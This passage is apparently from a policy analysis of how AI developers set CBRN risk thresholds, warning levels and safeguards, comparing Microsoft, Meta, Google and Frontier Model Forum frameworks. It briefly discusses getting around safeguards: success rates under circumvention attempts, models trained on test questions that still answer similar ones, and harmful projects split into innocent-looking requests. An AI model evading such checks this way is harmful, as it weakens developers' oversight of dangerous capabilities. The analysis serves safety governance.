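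### Microsoft's four levels

Microsoft sorts models into four levels of CBRN risk.

| Level | What the model does | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Refuses, or gives information that is already public | Ordinary release rules |
| Medium | Gives an expert some assistance in developing a known threat | Ordinary release rules |
| High | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert developing and delivering a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled person developing and delivering a known one | Further review and safeguards |
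| Critical | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or greatly lowers barriers to a low-skilled person developing and delivering a known one | Further review and safeguards |

Models at Microsoft's Medium level follow the same release rules as models at Low, although Medium looks like an intermediate level because it concerns partial help and ends before delivery. The Frontier Model Forum describes tiers in several frameworks as triggering action "well before intolerable risk levels are reached", but Microsoft's Medium level does not do this. Medium is the highest risk level allowed at release, so Microsoft must first apply safeguards that bring High and Critical models down to Medium or Low. If it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, it promises to pause development and deployment.

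Microsoft's levels don't specify how to classify a model that gives an expert meaningful uplift with a known threat. Medium covers some assistance with a known threat, and High covers experts only when the threat is novel. Microsoft could therefore leave such a model at Medium and add no safeguards, although California's definition could cover the same help if it created a material risk of mass harm. The Low level has a different problem, because a model can qualify by refusing to answer even though Microsoft assigns levels before it applies safeguards.

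Microsoft's real early trigger comes before any of these levels. It tests its most advanced models for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and tool use, and promises a deeper assessment of any that perform at the frontier. These abilities are easy to measure and the response is clear, but the results reveal very little about any particular stage of an attack. Microsoft also uses technical bottlenecks from its risk models to rule out some scenarios early.

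### Enabling capabilities and provisional ratings

In its June 2025 report on risk thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum uses the term "enabling capability threshold" for developers' main thresholds, including Google's critical levels and the capability thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI, though the term sounds like the name of a lower level. An enabling capability is one that could make extreme harm possible if a developer released the model without further safeguards. The Forum's example, taken from Meta, is "PhD level proficiency in biology", which an attacker might need but which is not enough for an attack.

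The Forum pairs this threshold with another on whether the model is safe enough to release or train further once safeguards are in place. A developer can then start with an ability it can measure and leave the harder question of remaining risk until later. But the Forum describes common practice and doesn't commit anyone to a response, writing only that crossing the first threshold signals that closer assessment and stronger protection are "potentially warranted".

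Meta has a firm rule of this kind, though for cyberattacks. Its testers give a model ten tries at each of several simple hacking exercises. If the model solves at least 75 percent of the exercises in any one category, Meta provisionally rates it High and will not release it in that form until it has completed harder, more realistic tests. A modest, measurable ability is therefore enough to restrict the model before its rating is final.

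For biology, Meta also begins with sensitive tests and moves on to human trials or expert red-teaming if a model does well. Its biology section sets no score for moving to the next step and gives no provisional rating. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, also begins with inexpensive tests and sets "pre-hazard thresholds" below its hazard thresholds.

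### Warning levels for reduced bottlenecks

An outside proposal, prompted by Anthropic's verdicts on Claude Mythos 5, would keep the whole-chain thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each warning level would cover one bottleneck and depend on something the developer can observe, such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial or how often they have to correct the model. The developer would commit in advance to the result that triggers stronger protection, and would have to justify not acting after that result. Under whole-chain wording, a developer can defend not acting by pointing to whatever remains unproven.

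This design is the closest to a single-stage trigger, and the least developed. The proposal does not specify the levels or the protection each would require. In Anthropic's exercises, if 16 hours count as two working days, the graders' estimates imply a speed-up of about 36 times for Mythos 5 but about 7.5 times for Mythos 5.2. The older model would have reached a warning level set at ten times, but the newer one would not, probably because the tasks differed. Developers would therefore have to specify the task as well as the number, and preferably measure how long the task takes without AI instead of asking graders to estimate it.

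| Design | What the developer measures | What follows | Promised in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's tracked level | Uplift that creates a material risk of significant harm | Safeguards and a review before external release | The process, but not the particular safeguards |
| Google's alert thresholds | Signs that a critical level may be near | Analysis and a response plan | Yes, though the plan may only move the alert |
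| Microsoft's Medium level | Some help for an expert with a known threat | Ordinary release rules | No extra safeguards |
| Microsoft's early tests | General abilities | Deeper assessment | Yes |
| Enabling capability thresholds | Abilities that could make extreme harm possible | Closer assessment and possibly stronger safeguards | Depends on each developer |
| Proposed warning levels | Progress at a particular bottleneck | Stronger protection | Yes in principle, but the details are missing |

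Vague commitments are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and several companies have since revised their frameworks, but many commitments were missing or too vague to show what a developer would do. Adding an intermediate level to a framework with these gaps helps little unless the developer also specifies what it will do when a model reaches that level.

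### Choosing cut-offs and counting the costs

Every design needs a cut-off, and each additional level needs another. Microsoft has to distinguish "some assistance" from "meaningful uplift", and Google has to distinguish significant harm from severe harm. A number makes the decision easier to check, but it may be no less arbitrary. Meta publishes an illustrative standard for its biological safeguards, under which a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on one set of questions, and at least 40 percent of the time when testers try a typical range of methods to get around the safeguards. Outsiders can check whether a model meets these figures, but Meta does not explain why 40 percent is enough.

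The burden of a low cut-off falls largely on legitimate researchers. Suppose a million conversations about biology include ten with would-be attackers. A filter that stops nine of those ten and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others would interrupt about 10,000 legitimate conversations. The earlier a trigger applies, the sooner researchers face these interruptions, possibly because of a model that posed little danger. Developers can reduce the interruptions by giving verified scientists wider access, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that identity checks raise privacy concerns and may exclude legitimate users.

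This is another reason to match the response to the evidence. If a strong result at one stage leads only to a larger trial, a false alarm wastes the developer's time and money, but if the response is a broad block on biology questions, it keeps thousands of scientists from getting answers.

### Tuning to the test, and what to publish

If a test score triggers a burdensome response, a developer has a reason to keep the score low. It might train away only the abilities the test covers, leaving similar ones in place, or choose a test that its model is likely to fail. A developer can also tune a model to the test by accident. A model that has seen the questions in training may look more capable than it is, which can cause a false alarm. More dangerously, a model trained on the test questions may reliably refuse them but still answer similar ones. Meta therefore withholds some of its ability and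 refusal tests from the teams that train its models.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. For its early checks, Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 percent, to leave room to detect improvement. A trigger written as a score on a named benchmark needs rewriting whenever that benchmark becomes too easy, while a whole-chain threshold can stay the same as developers replace the tests they use to assess it.

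A good single-stage trigger specifies the stage and how much help matters, but publishing it could show attackers which stages developers think matter most. Meta withholds the steps in its threat scenarios for this reason. Microsoft promises to limit hazardous information in what it publishes, but also suggests that documents accompanying a model could list tasks that the model reliably fails and would have to perform to be rated High or Critical. In biology, such a list could help outsiders check the rating, but could also reveal which obstacles still limit attackers.

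Developers could publish the type of user, the baseline, the required improvement and the response, but disclose the stage and test materials only to regulators and trusted assessors. Outsiders would still have to trust those assessors. Whole-chain wordings largely avoid the need for secrecy in the threshold itself, since a company can publish "create and deploy" without revealing anything useful to an attacker. The company would still need to withhold some details when explaining the evidence for its verdict.

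### Why safeguards can target one stage

A threshold determines whether a model needs safeguards, and the developer then decides which stages of the chain they should cover. These can differ from the stages the threshold covers, because an attacker has to complete every stage, so blocking one may be enough. In the product formula, dividing the chance of success at any one stage by ten also divides the chance of completing the whole chain by ten, as long as the other chances stay the same.

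Safeguards on a model have a more limited effect, because a user who is refused help with a stage can still do whatever they could have done without the model. In the earlier example, a model doubled a novice's chance at each of the five stages, making success 32 times as likely. If the developer blocks help with one stage, success is still 16 times as likely as without the model. But if a group is good at four stages and the model helps only with the fifth, blocking that help removes the entire increase. A safeguard on one stage therefore works best where users have little chance of succeeding without the model.

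Controls outside the model can make a stage harder than it was before the model existed. The Frontier Model Forum's catalogue includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, checking the identity of people who buy sensitive materials or equipment, and overseeing automated laboratories. These controls apply whichever AI model a person uses, even if they use none. AI developers can support them by sharing information about misuse and helping to improve screening tools.

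Alternative routes weaken any safeguard of this kind. In the earlier example of a stage with three routes, closing one lowers the chance of passing it only from 0.49 to 0.36. The Forum also warns that filters on individual requests can miss a harmful project when each request looks innocent, so it lists monitoring of users' behaviour over time alongside such filters.
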